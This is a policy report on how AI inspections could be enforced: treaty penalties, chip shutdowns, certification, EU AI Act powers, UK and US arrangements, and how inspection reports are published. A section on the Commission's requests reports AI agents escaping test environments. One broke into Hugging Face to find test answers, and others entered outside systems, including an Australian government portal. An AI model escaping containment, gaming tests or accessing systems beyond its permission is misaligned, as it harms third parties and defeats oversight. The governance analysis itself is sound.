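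Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that after FATF removes a country from its list, inflows regain only 40% to 70% of what they lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. Incomplete recovery strengthens the threat of listing but weakens the reward for reform once a country is listed. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold excluded China because of its size and other unusual features. Neither study shows that a list would put much pressure on China or the United States.

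An AI inspectorate could publish a list of countries where it can't verify what large data centres are doing. Chip exporters, lenders and cloud customers might then become more cautious. But banks respond to FATF's country lists partly because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money, and a company that rents chips in an unverified data centre usually faces no comparable risk. The list would have more effect if governments required companies to act on it. The American export rule of November 2026, which sets out red flags for foreign data centres, already does this on a small scale.

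Even then, the inspectorate would need to measure how much access listed countries give inspectors, as well as how much money they lose. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results do not show whether grey-listing reduces money laundering. Similarly, a country could lose investment because of an AI list and still refuse to let inspectors see its logs.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

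A more direct consequence is to switch off the operator's chips. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a rule for doing this when verification tools fall short. An AI agreement should apply the rule to withheld records too, because inspectors without the logs are no better able to verify compliance than inspectors without the tools to interpret them. Otherwise, an honest operator could have its chips switched off because the tools are poor, while an obstructive operator kept its chips running.

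The institute puts the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 100,000 chips in the invented data centre would cost $3.1 billion. If the chips are useful for four years, leaving them idle wastes about $2.1 million a day, before counting lost customers. An operator that produced the three missing days of logs within a day would lose little, while one that took a month would lose $64 million. Nobody has to calculate a suitable fine, because the loss grows with the delay.

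A developer might willingly pay a fine to get a valuable model, and let a forbidden training run continue while lawyers argue. A shutdown stops the run but can't undo one that has already finished, so the operator may still keep whatever it trained during the missing three days.

The draft treaty also allows milder restrictions. The technical body can limit the speed of the chips or the connections between them, so that they can still run existing models but can't easily train large new ones. Such a limit might be a sensible response on the first day of the invented operator's dispute, followed by a full shutdown if the operator didn't hand over the logs. The technical body can also refuse permission for a monitored training run if it doesn't get enough access to the training data, and factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop producing AI chips.

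The rule is less automatic than it looks, because either the United States or China could veto a shutdown. Even without the veto, inspectors would depend on someone in the country to turn off the power.

The institute mentions a technical alternative but leaves it out of the draft. Manufacturers could build AI chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A government that wanted to penalise obstruction could decline to renew. One country could then impose the penalty instead of blocking it, much as snapback allowed with the UN sanctions on Iran. But a hostile government could also shut down another country's data centres for no good reason, and hackers would have a strong incentive to attack the licensing system.

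### Making trade depend on certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn certification by regulating its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

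Sanctions usually suffer because each government wants others to bear the cost of enforcing them. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a transition period, a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certification. A government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country could then lose access to AI markets itself. This would reverse the usual coordination problem, since governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

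The proposal would also keep foreign inspectors further from company secrets. National regulators would deal with the developers, and the international organisation would mainly check whether the regulators were doing their job. In the invented case, it would normally ask whether the national regulator had obtained the missing logs, rather than request them itself, and might withdraw the country's certification if the regulator kept letting operators refuse. The drawback is that this penalty would be slower and would also affect companies that did nothing wrong.

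A larger gap is that the scheme covers civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The invented operator might therefore escape the scheme altogether by saying its chips were doing such work. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell by looking at a car or a medicine which country's AI helped design it.

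Chips are easier to control than goods made with AI. Belfield proposes allowing countries to import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. With so few suppliers, a refusal to sell can work without every country joining.

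But an export ban doesn't affect chips that have already arrived. The invented data centre could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days without buying another chip. A threat to stop deliveries might persuade a government that plans to expand its data centres over several years, but it wouldn't persuade one that needs only another month. The agreement would also need the switch-off rule for urgent cases.

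### Countries that can hit back

These penalties are weakest against the countries that matter most. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and the American government has influence over many of the foreign companies that make them. Taiwan produces most of the advanced processors, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. A country with none of these industries would lose a lot if foreign suppliers stopped selling to it. The United States would lose far less, although it couldn't easily replace its Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers.

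China is harder to pressure for a different reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has already used part of the threat. China is also building its own chip supply chain, which would reduce the effect of future bans. Easing existing restrictions might work better than adding new ones. Iran accepted its closest inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and China might open some data centres in exchange for chips. Those chip sales would need careful limits, since they would increase the computing power that inspectors had to watch.

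A large country can also retaliate. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need. Within weeks the United States and China agreed to a truce and suspended some of their newest export restrictions. A government that faces serious losses can change its law or stop enforcing it, even if the law makes the penalty automatic so that it is hard to bargain away. Under the certification scheme, other countries would then have to decertify that government, but few would want to start a trade war with the United States or China over another country's logs.

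A country could try to escape by leaving the agreement, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft treaty therefore requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. The institute acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. A country willing to break the agreement may also be willing to break its withdrawal rules.

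The United States and China would probably need a penalty that each could impose at home. If China withheld records, for example, the United States could suspend access to comparable American records until China produced them. Suspending access is easier to carry out than a trade ban and costs less, but it also leaves both countries knowing less. They should therefore reserve it for persistent refusals and continue the most important monitoring during any dispute.

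### When the trigger is wrong

An automatic penalty also falls on innocent states more often. Suppose a compliant state has a 5% chance of facing a mistaken finding, and the other numbers are the same as in the opening example. Its expected penalty is $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 0.75$ if a political body has to act, and $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ if the penalty is automatic. The further votes a political body requires let guilty states escape, but they also give innocent states a chance to explain themselves.

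Chinese companies had years before a trading ban, which left plenty of time to correct a mistake. An AI agreement can't wait years, because a data centre can finish a dangerous training run in a month. It could start with penalties that are easy to reverse and add lasting ones later. The operator might have to slow or switch off the chips as soon as the five-day deadline passed, while sanctions or the loss of certification would require a proper finding and an appeal.

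Even a temporary shutdown can do lasting harm, because customers may move elsewhere and never return. Countries removed from FATF's grey list have similarly found that banks that left did not always come back. If inspectors shut down a data centre by mistake, the agreement should require compensation for the operator. This would make honest operators less afraid of the rule and give inspectors a reason to check their evidence. Operators that caused the mistake by withholding records should not be compensated, because paying them would encourage obstruction.

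### From sanctions to force

The institute's other penalties for violating the draft treaty increase in severity. The Executive Council can require more monitoring, restrict AI work, demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or, as the most severe step, recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

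The Executive Council has to agree on each of these responses by consensus, so none is automatic. But Article XII lets a single party take Protective Actions, without a prior vote by the Executive Council or the Security Council, if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty or is about to.

Under the draft, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly identify its targets and say what would make it stop, and it can't use force to take territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action followed the rules.

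The institute argues that states will defend themselves against a threat this serious whatever a treaty says. In its view, saying so openly makes the deterrent clearer and allows the treaty to restrain abuse. This argument is reasonable if a state is about to build something that could kill everyone. But it is hard to tell when that is true, and states often have incomplete evidence and very little time to decide.

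Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The limit for a training run is $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the invented agreement. The invented data centre could reach that limit in about seven hours, so ten such runs could fit in the three days missing from its logs. A hostile neighbour could present the missing logs as credible evidence of such an attempt, even though honest operators also withhold records. The treaty should state that a refusal alone never justifies force.

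The review after an attack offers little protection if the attacker is the United States or China, since either could block a decision against itself. The legal basis for such an attack is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but treating a training run as one would be hard to justify.

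The institute cites the 1998 air strikes on Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. After each, inspectors lost most of their access for more than a year, though both countries had already been obstructing them. Bombing a data centre would destroy the records that inspectors wanted to see and give operators elsewhere a new reason to hide where their chips are and how they use them.

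## How obstruction by an AI company can be escalated today

No AI treaty is in force, so a tester or official whom an AI company turns away can rely only on domestic law or the company's own promises. The strongest law is the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information from developers, examine their models, keep them off the European market and fine companies that don't cooperate. The Commission investigates, makes the finding and sets the penalty itself, without referring a refusal to a separate political body. Its AI Office carries out most of this work.

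These powers concern *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. They apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

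### Requests for information and model evaluations

The first formal step is usually a request for information under *Article 91* of the Act, as published by the European Commission. The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. In its request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. A company can answer through its lawyers, but it remains responsible if their answer is incomplete or misleading.

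The Act has no standard deadline like the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the Commission sets one each time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission grant an extension if the company gives good reasons before the deadline. The Commission must consider whether the extra time would harm its investigation, which is some protection against a series of individually reasonable delays.

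If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a danger of large-scale harm in the EU. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is one reason to open such an investigation. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives, but the board can't veto it.

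The July rules allow the Commission to demand access to the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also demand the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. The rules also cover obstruction that falls short of refusal. A company may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify a minimum speed so that the company can't provide a connection too slow to use. The Commission can also have the company turn off its logs of the evaluators' activity where that is necessary to keep the tests confidential.

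Outside experts can carry out the evaluation for the Commission. The Commission must consider their links to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous year. The developer can object in writing if it thinks an expert is unqualified or biased, but it can't veto the expert. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty requires the inspected party to approve the inspection team. Another advantage of the European arrangement is that an obstructed expert already works for the body that can fine the developer.

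These powers would help only partly with the three missing days of logs in the invented case. The Commission could ask a developer for records of its training runs if it needed them to assess compliance. But Articles 91 and 92 bind the companies that provide models, and a data centre operator might only rent out chips. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an operator with a real military customer could probably withhold those logs in Europe too.

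### What a refusal costs

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a company that breaks the Act's main rules intentionally or negligently. It also makes several failures to cooperate punishable in themselves:

- failing to supply documents or information requested under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92;
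- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93.

The Commission therefore only has to show that a company intentionally or negligently failed to cooperate, not that it was hiding a dangerous model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But if its turnover had tripled to €60 billion by the time of the decision, and the Commission was still using the previous year's figure, the maximum fine would be only 1% of its current turnover. A developer growing that fast might prefer to pay the fine than reveal something that could stop its growth.

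Losing the European market would hurt such a company more. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a company might delay that request by blocking the evaluation. The Commission can ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn without meeting that condition, wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". If the company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the case.

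In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. A refusal of access might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still need some reason to think the model was dangerous, which is harder to find when the company won't let anyone examine it.

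Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must also let the company see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed. Article 94 applies the EU's general rules on product enforcement. These require an authority to give reasons for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The possibility of an increase should discourage companies from appealing merely to gain time.

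These are reasonable protections against a large fine, but they are slow compared with a training run. In the 21 days allowed for a reply, the invented data centre could carry out $7.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, almost three quarters of the computation in a run that its operator would have to declare. A market ban wouldn't interrupt the run either, because it would only keep the model from European customers, and the Commission can't switch off chips in Texas.

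The Commission also seems unable to charge a company for each day it refuses. Article 101 and the July rules both mention periodic penalty payments, but the paragraph that authorises penalties provides only for fines. The Commission must take the duration of an infringement into account when it sets a fine, so a long refusal should lead to a larger fine than a short one. It has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

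### Getting through the door

A separate power, in *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added to the Act in 2026, lets the AI Office enter buildings. It covers certain AI *systems*, the finished products that companies build from models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office oversees systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

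During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If anyone obstructs them, the national authorities must help, and can call the police. Some countries require a judge's permission for this. The judge may check that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not reconsider whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data, which would be useful if logs might be lost during a legal dispute over them.

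However, the premises must be in the EU. Police can get officials into an office in Dublin but not one in San Francisco, where a developer may keep the people and records the officials want to see. Providing false information about a system also carries a smaller maximum fine than obstructing a model evaluation: €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq.

### From the Mythos talks to the first requests

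The value of a legal right of access became an issue in the spring of 2026, when the Commission wanted to examine Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that had prompted widespread concern about AI-assisted hacking. In May, Anthropic's rival OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had already held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting that far. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had refused anything.

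According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said of the wider dispute that the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Stan reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos.

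The PCAOB credited the threat of delisting for China's cooperation, and the August deadline may have had a similar effect here. The timing fits, but the two sides were already talking, and a developer might want European governments to prepare for a model that could attack their systems. Anthropic had no duty to give the Commission access in May. The slow talks weren't obstruction in the legal sense, but they left the Commission unable to examine one of the models that worried it most.

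The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent AI companies two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. In one set, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks about compliance.

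Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title matters because in EU competition law a company can lawfully ignore a simple request, although any answer it gives must not mislead. Article 75a has the same rule for AI systems. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and can be fined under Article 101 if it doesn't. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, which is the more natural reading of the Act, but a company fined for not answering could cite the title to contest the fine.

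Nobody has had to settle the question so far, because the companies replied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped from test environments.

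The best-known escape began in July, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the software around its test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for the answers to the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. Anthropic then reviewed over 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

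Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

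That makes enforcement difficult. Concealing an incident obstructs the Commission, but a company that never recorded the incident can truthfully say it has nothing to hand over. The Commission might still treat the missing records as negligence, since Article 101 covers negligently incomplete information, but it would have to show that a careful developer would have kept better records. If it can't, companies will have an incentive to log less.

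Hardwareluxx found no breach or sanction when it reported on the requests, and in late November Uuk said the Commission was still gathering information. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support every step from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also asked for the means to check developers' claims, such as those about compute use, because the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations. The Commission is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

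### Models that haven't been released

The Commission's right to this information may depend on whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

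A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* has proposed a middle position. The Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if the model escaped and affected the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. This reading is defensible, because an agent attacking real companies is not confined to a laboratory. But it means the Commission could demand answers about an unreleased model only after the model had done damage.

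A company could refuse to answer on the ground that the Act doesn't apply, and a court might agree. The refusal would then be lawful, and the Commission could not find that the company had obstructed it. Developers may use their most capable models internally for months before release. An AI agreement meant to prevent accidents would need to give inspectors a right of access at that stage, in terms clear enough that no company could dispute this right in the middle of an incident.

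### The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal right of access, yet in May it was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly. Through good relations with the developers, it gained access sooner than the Commission did under the AI Act. By September it had lost some of that access and could do nothing about it.

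Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI, although similar American bodies tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. The Financial Times cited British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. ITPro had not received confirmation of the request from either company when it published its report. AISI did test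 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which fits that policy only if American authorities had tested it first.

None of this was a breach, because Anthropic had no obligation to let AISI test the model. There was therefore no missed deadline, no finding to make and no penalty to impose. The dispute reached Parliament through a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete pointed out that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI was in daily conversation with the company and others in the industry. His restraint is understandable, since a tester who publicly accuses a developer of obstruction may be denied the next model too.

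Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in mid-September for AISI to have a statutory footing. A statute that only confirmed AISI's existence would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament would have to require developers to give access, set a penalty for refusing, and accept that a developer might keep a model out of the British market rather than comply.

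The reported White House request raises a problem that a statute can't fully solve, because the company may be willing to cooperate while its own government wants it to wait. The Commission could face the same problem, and Article 101 contains no exception for a developer that withholds access because a foreign government asked it to. The company could try to avoid the conflict by delaying its European release until the American tests were over. A delay of a few weeks would satisfy both governments, but European officials would still learn about a dangerous model later than American officials.

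### American state laws

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to admit inspectors, so the main legal duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

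The Californian law doesn't require an outside audit or give testers a right to enter, but refusing them access could still violate it indirectly. A large developer has to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If it promises them a certain kind of access and then withholds it, it has failed to follow its own framework, and an obstructed tester could take that complaint to the attorney general. But the developer writes the promise, so a cautious one can keep it vague. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on these risks, so outside evaluators have less protection than those employees do.

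New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and on incident reports, which developers must generally file within 72 hours. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

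These fines are tiny compared with the European maximum. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general brings bad publicity and demands for internal documents, so the total harm to the company could be much greater than the fine. Even so, the threat of a $1 million fine would not persuade a developer to reveal a serious secret.

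California may strengthen its rules. According to Fladgate, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert group on 18 September to recommend improvements within two months and to advance work on a "kill switch" for rogue models. California would do more to address obstruction by giving accredited auditors a right of entry, and requiring them to report any refusal to the attorney general, than by raising the fine for a company that breaks a framework it wrote itself.

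### Auditors and evaluators whom the companies invite

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with them, and that Trump would name an overseer for the arrangement. The Accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. An auditor shut out by the company could complain to the board committee, but its members owe their positions to the company. The overseer could embarrass the company or urge the government to act, but has no power under the Accord to compel the company to cooperate.

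Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific promise to bring an outside evaluation team into the company's offices, with desks, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support for the plan within hours. Ough notes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026) that evaluators have usually worked on a limited and precarious basis, often remotely.

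Amodei also promised that the evaluators could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including "the access they received or didn't receive". Chemical weapons inspectors must similarly report on access after every challenge inspection. This matters because an evaluator who can publish only test results may have to leave readers thinking that the tests were complete.

Publication is also the only remedy the promise provides. No regulator has to read the report, and the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the result. Ough notes that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Evaluators who want to keep their access may also tolerate small refusals. The promise would be stronger if the company agreed to a fixed term with them and gave the same access terms to a second team that could replace them.

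European law could give such a report more force. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. Mondaq explains that a well-supported complaint from one of those companies could lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. An embedded evaluator's account of being refused access could do the same. The Commission could then demand what the company had been free to refuse the evaluator, and fine the company if it didn't comply. The evaluator's contract would need to allow such reporting, since a strict confidentiality clause could make it risky to send the AI Office anything beyond the published findings.

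Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. If they sign it, an obstructed tester could sue for breach of contract, which neither the Accord nor Amodei's promise clearly allows. But the tests would use the companies' programming interfaces and cover models already on sale, so a company could honour the agreement and still keep its rival away from training records, security arrangements and unreleased models.

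### What a legislature can do

Legislators usually hear about a refusal after other routes have failed or when no other route exists, as happened with Mythos 5.1. They can call witnesses, publish documents and criticise a company in front of voters. Their formal powers depend heavily on where the company is. The US Congress can subpoena an American developer and seek to punish it for contempt. A House of Commons committee has little power over an executive who stays in California, and Anthropic faced no formal penalty for declining the European legislators' invitation.

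Parliaments also depend on someone telling them what happened. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't disclose this until 23 September. A parliament can't question a company about an intrusion it doesn't know about, and by the time it finds out, the relevant records may be gone.

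A hearing therefore does a company little direct harm. It takes some executives' time, produces awkward headlines and perhaps loses the company a few customers. Parliamentary attention didn't restore British access, as the second reported loss came three weeks after the first, though the White House may have been the obstacle by then. The larger threat is that a hearing leads to a law. Developers have more reason to take this seriously in the United States now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections. Voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Trump could still veto a bill, and a company might judge that it can finish several more models before Congress passes one.

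### Where a complaint can go

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Is access a duty? | Who receives the complaint? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | AI Office or experts working for the Commission | Yes | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; loss of the EU market |
| EU AI Act: certain AI systems | AI Office, on site | Yes, at premises in the EU | AI Office, with help from national authorities and police | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for false information |
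| UK testing | AISI | No | No formal recipient; a parliamentary committee can ask questions | None |
| California | No dedicated inspectorate | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | No outside auditor; a state office oversees developers' filings | The main duties concern frameworks and incident reports | State oversight office or attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
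| White House Accord | External auditor | No legal duty | Board committee or presidential overseer | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside team in the company's offices | Only by the company's promise | The public | None |

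## When inspection findings are published, and who decides

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can complain only to the public, and only if the terms of its access let it publish. Older inspectorates follow four kinds of publication rule. Some keep a report secret unless a governing body releases it. Some need the inspected party's consent to publish, and some publish their reports routinely. Others publish a criticism only if the inspected party won't cooperate or doesn't fix the problem.

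### Secret unless a governing body releases it

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, bars the agency from publishing what it learns in a country. The agency may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it. It must have a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned to publish even summary figures on nuclear material. The Director General's reports on individual countries therefore go to governments marked as restricted, and the marking stays until the Board removes it.

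Diplomats often pass the IAEA's reports on tense cases to journalists within hours. The November 2026 report on Iran, for example, appeared on Tabnak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the confidentiality clause in the IAEA's Statute hasn't stopped the agency from publishing regular, detailed reports on its field. That is fair for general reports, but the public relies heavily on leaks for the country reports that matter in a dispute.

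Leaks are a poor way to inform the public. The leaker picks the moment and sometimes the passage, and the agency can hardly correct a misreading without confirming what a restricted document contains. Under an AI agreement, reports might not leak at all. IAEA reports reach dozens of governments, but the institute's Executive Council would start with two members. A report that only Washington and Beijing had read would be less likely to leak, and the source would be easier to trace.

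### Published if the inspected party agrees

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) sends independent experts into prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals. Under Article 11 of the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture*, the committee's report on a visit is confidential, but if the state asks, the committee must publish it with any comments from the state.

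Most states ask for their reports to be published. The country figures in the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) add up to 519 reports sent to the Council of Europe's 46 current members by the end of 2025, of which 496 (96%) were public. In about 1996, 44 out of 60 (73%) were public, though the CPT said many of the unpublished reports had only recently gone to governments. Some states have given up the choice by agreeing in advance to the publication of every report. An earlier CPT count found eight such states, and by February 2026 there were twenty.

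Russia allowed the committee to publish 4 of its 27 reports on the country. The 23 it withheld equal the number still unpublished for all 46 current members combined. A consent rule works well for states that don't much mind what the inspectors say, but it fails for the states outsiders most need to know about. Still, when nearly every government publishes, withholding is conspicuous, and people will draw conclusions from it, much as they would from a refusal in a regime where honest parties rarely refuse.

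It took the CPT over thirty years and dozens of states to get there. With only a handful of leading AI developers, each could point to another that was keeping its report private. Relying on consent is also slow. Bulgaria accepted automatic publication early, yet the report on a September 2024 visit came out only in August 2025. A developer might release and retire an AI model in that time.

### Published as a matter of routine

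Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes inspection records for all 36 sites it regulates, with headline findings and regulatory outcomes. Publication requires no vote or consent. But ONR's *Construction (Design and Management)* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, illustrates that public records can still be very hard to use.

The requester wanted a list of problems with concrete, building structures and lightning protection since January 2021. They asked only for the date, site, subject, rating and status of each, and expressly excluded drawings, layouts and vulnerabilities. ONR confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it on grounds of cost. Its systems couldn't filter records by theme, so staff would have needed more than the 24 hours the law allows to read years of records by hand. ONR pointed the requester to its public search page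 instead. The public can therefore look up one site, but can't easily find out which sites share a fault.

A public table of access requests would be easy to keep for AI inspections if it were planned from the start. For each request, inspectors could record the date, the site, what they asked for, what they got and whether the matter was still open. Readers could then see ten partial refusals by the same operator in one place instead of having to find them in ten separate documents.

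The European Union has already faced a version of this choice over data centres' energy use. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators to report their energy and water use, but later rules keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Nico Schmidt of Investigate Europe told Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, that the confidentiality clause matched a proposal from Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope almost word for word. The European Commission later urged national authorities not to release the data. According to Schmidt's unofficial contacts there, the reason was that operators might stop reporting if the public could see their figures.

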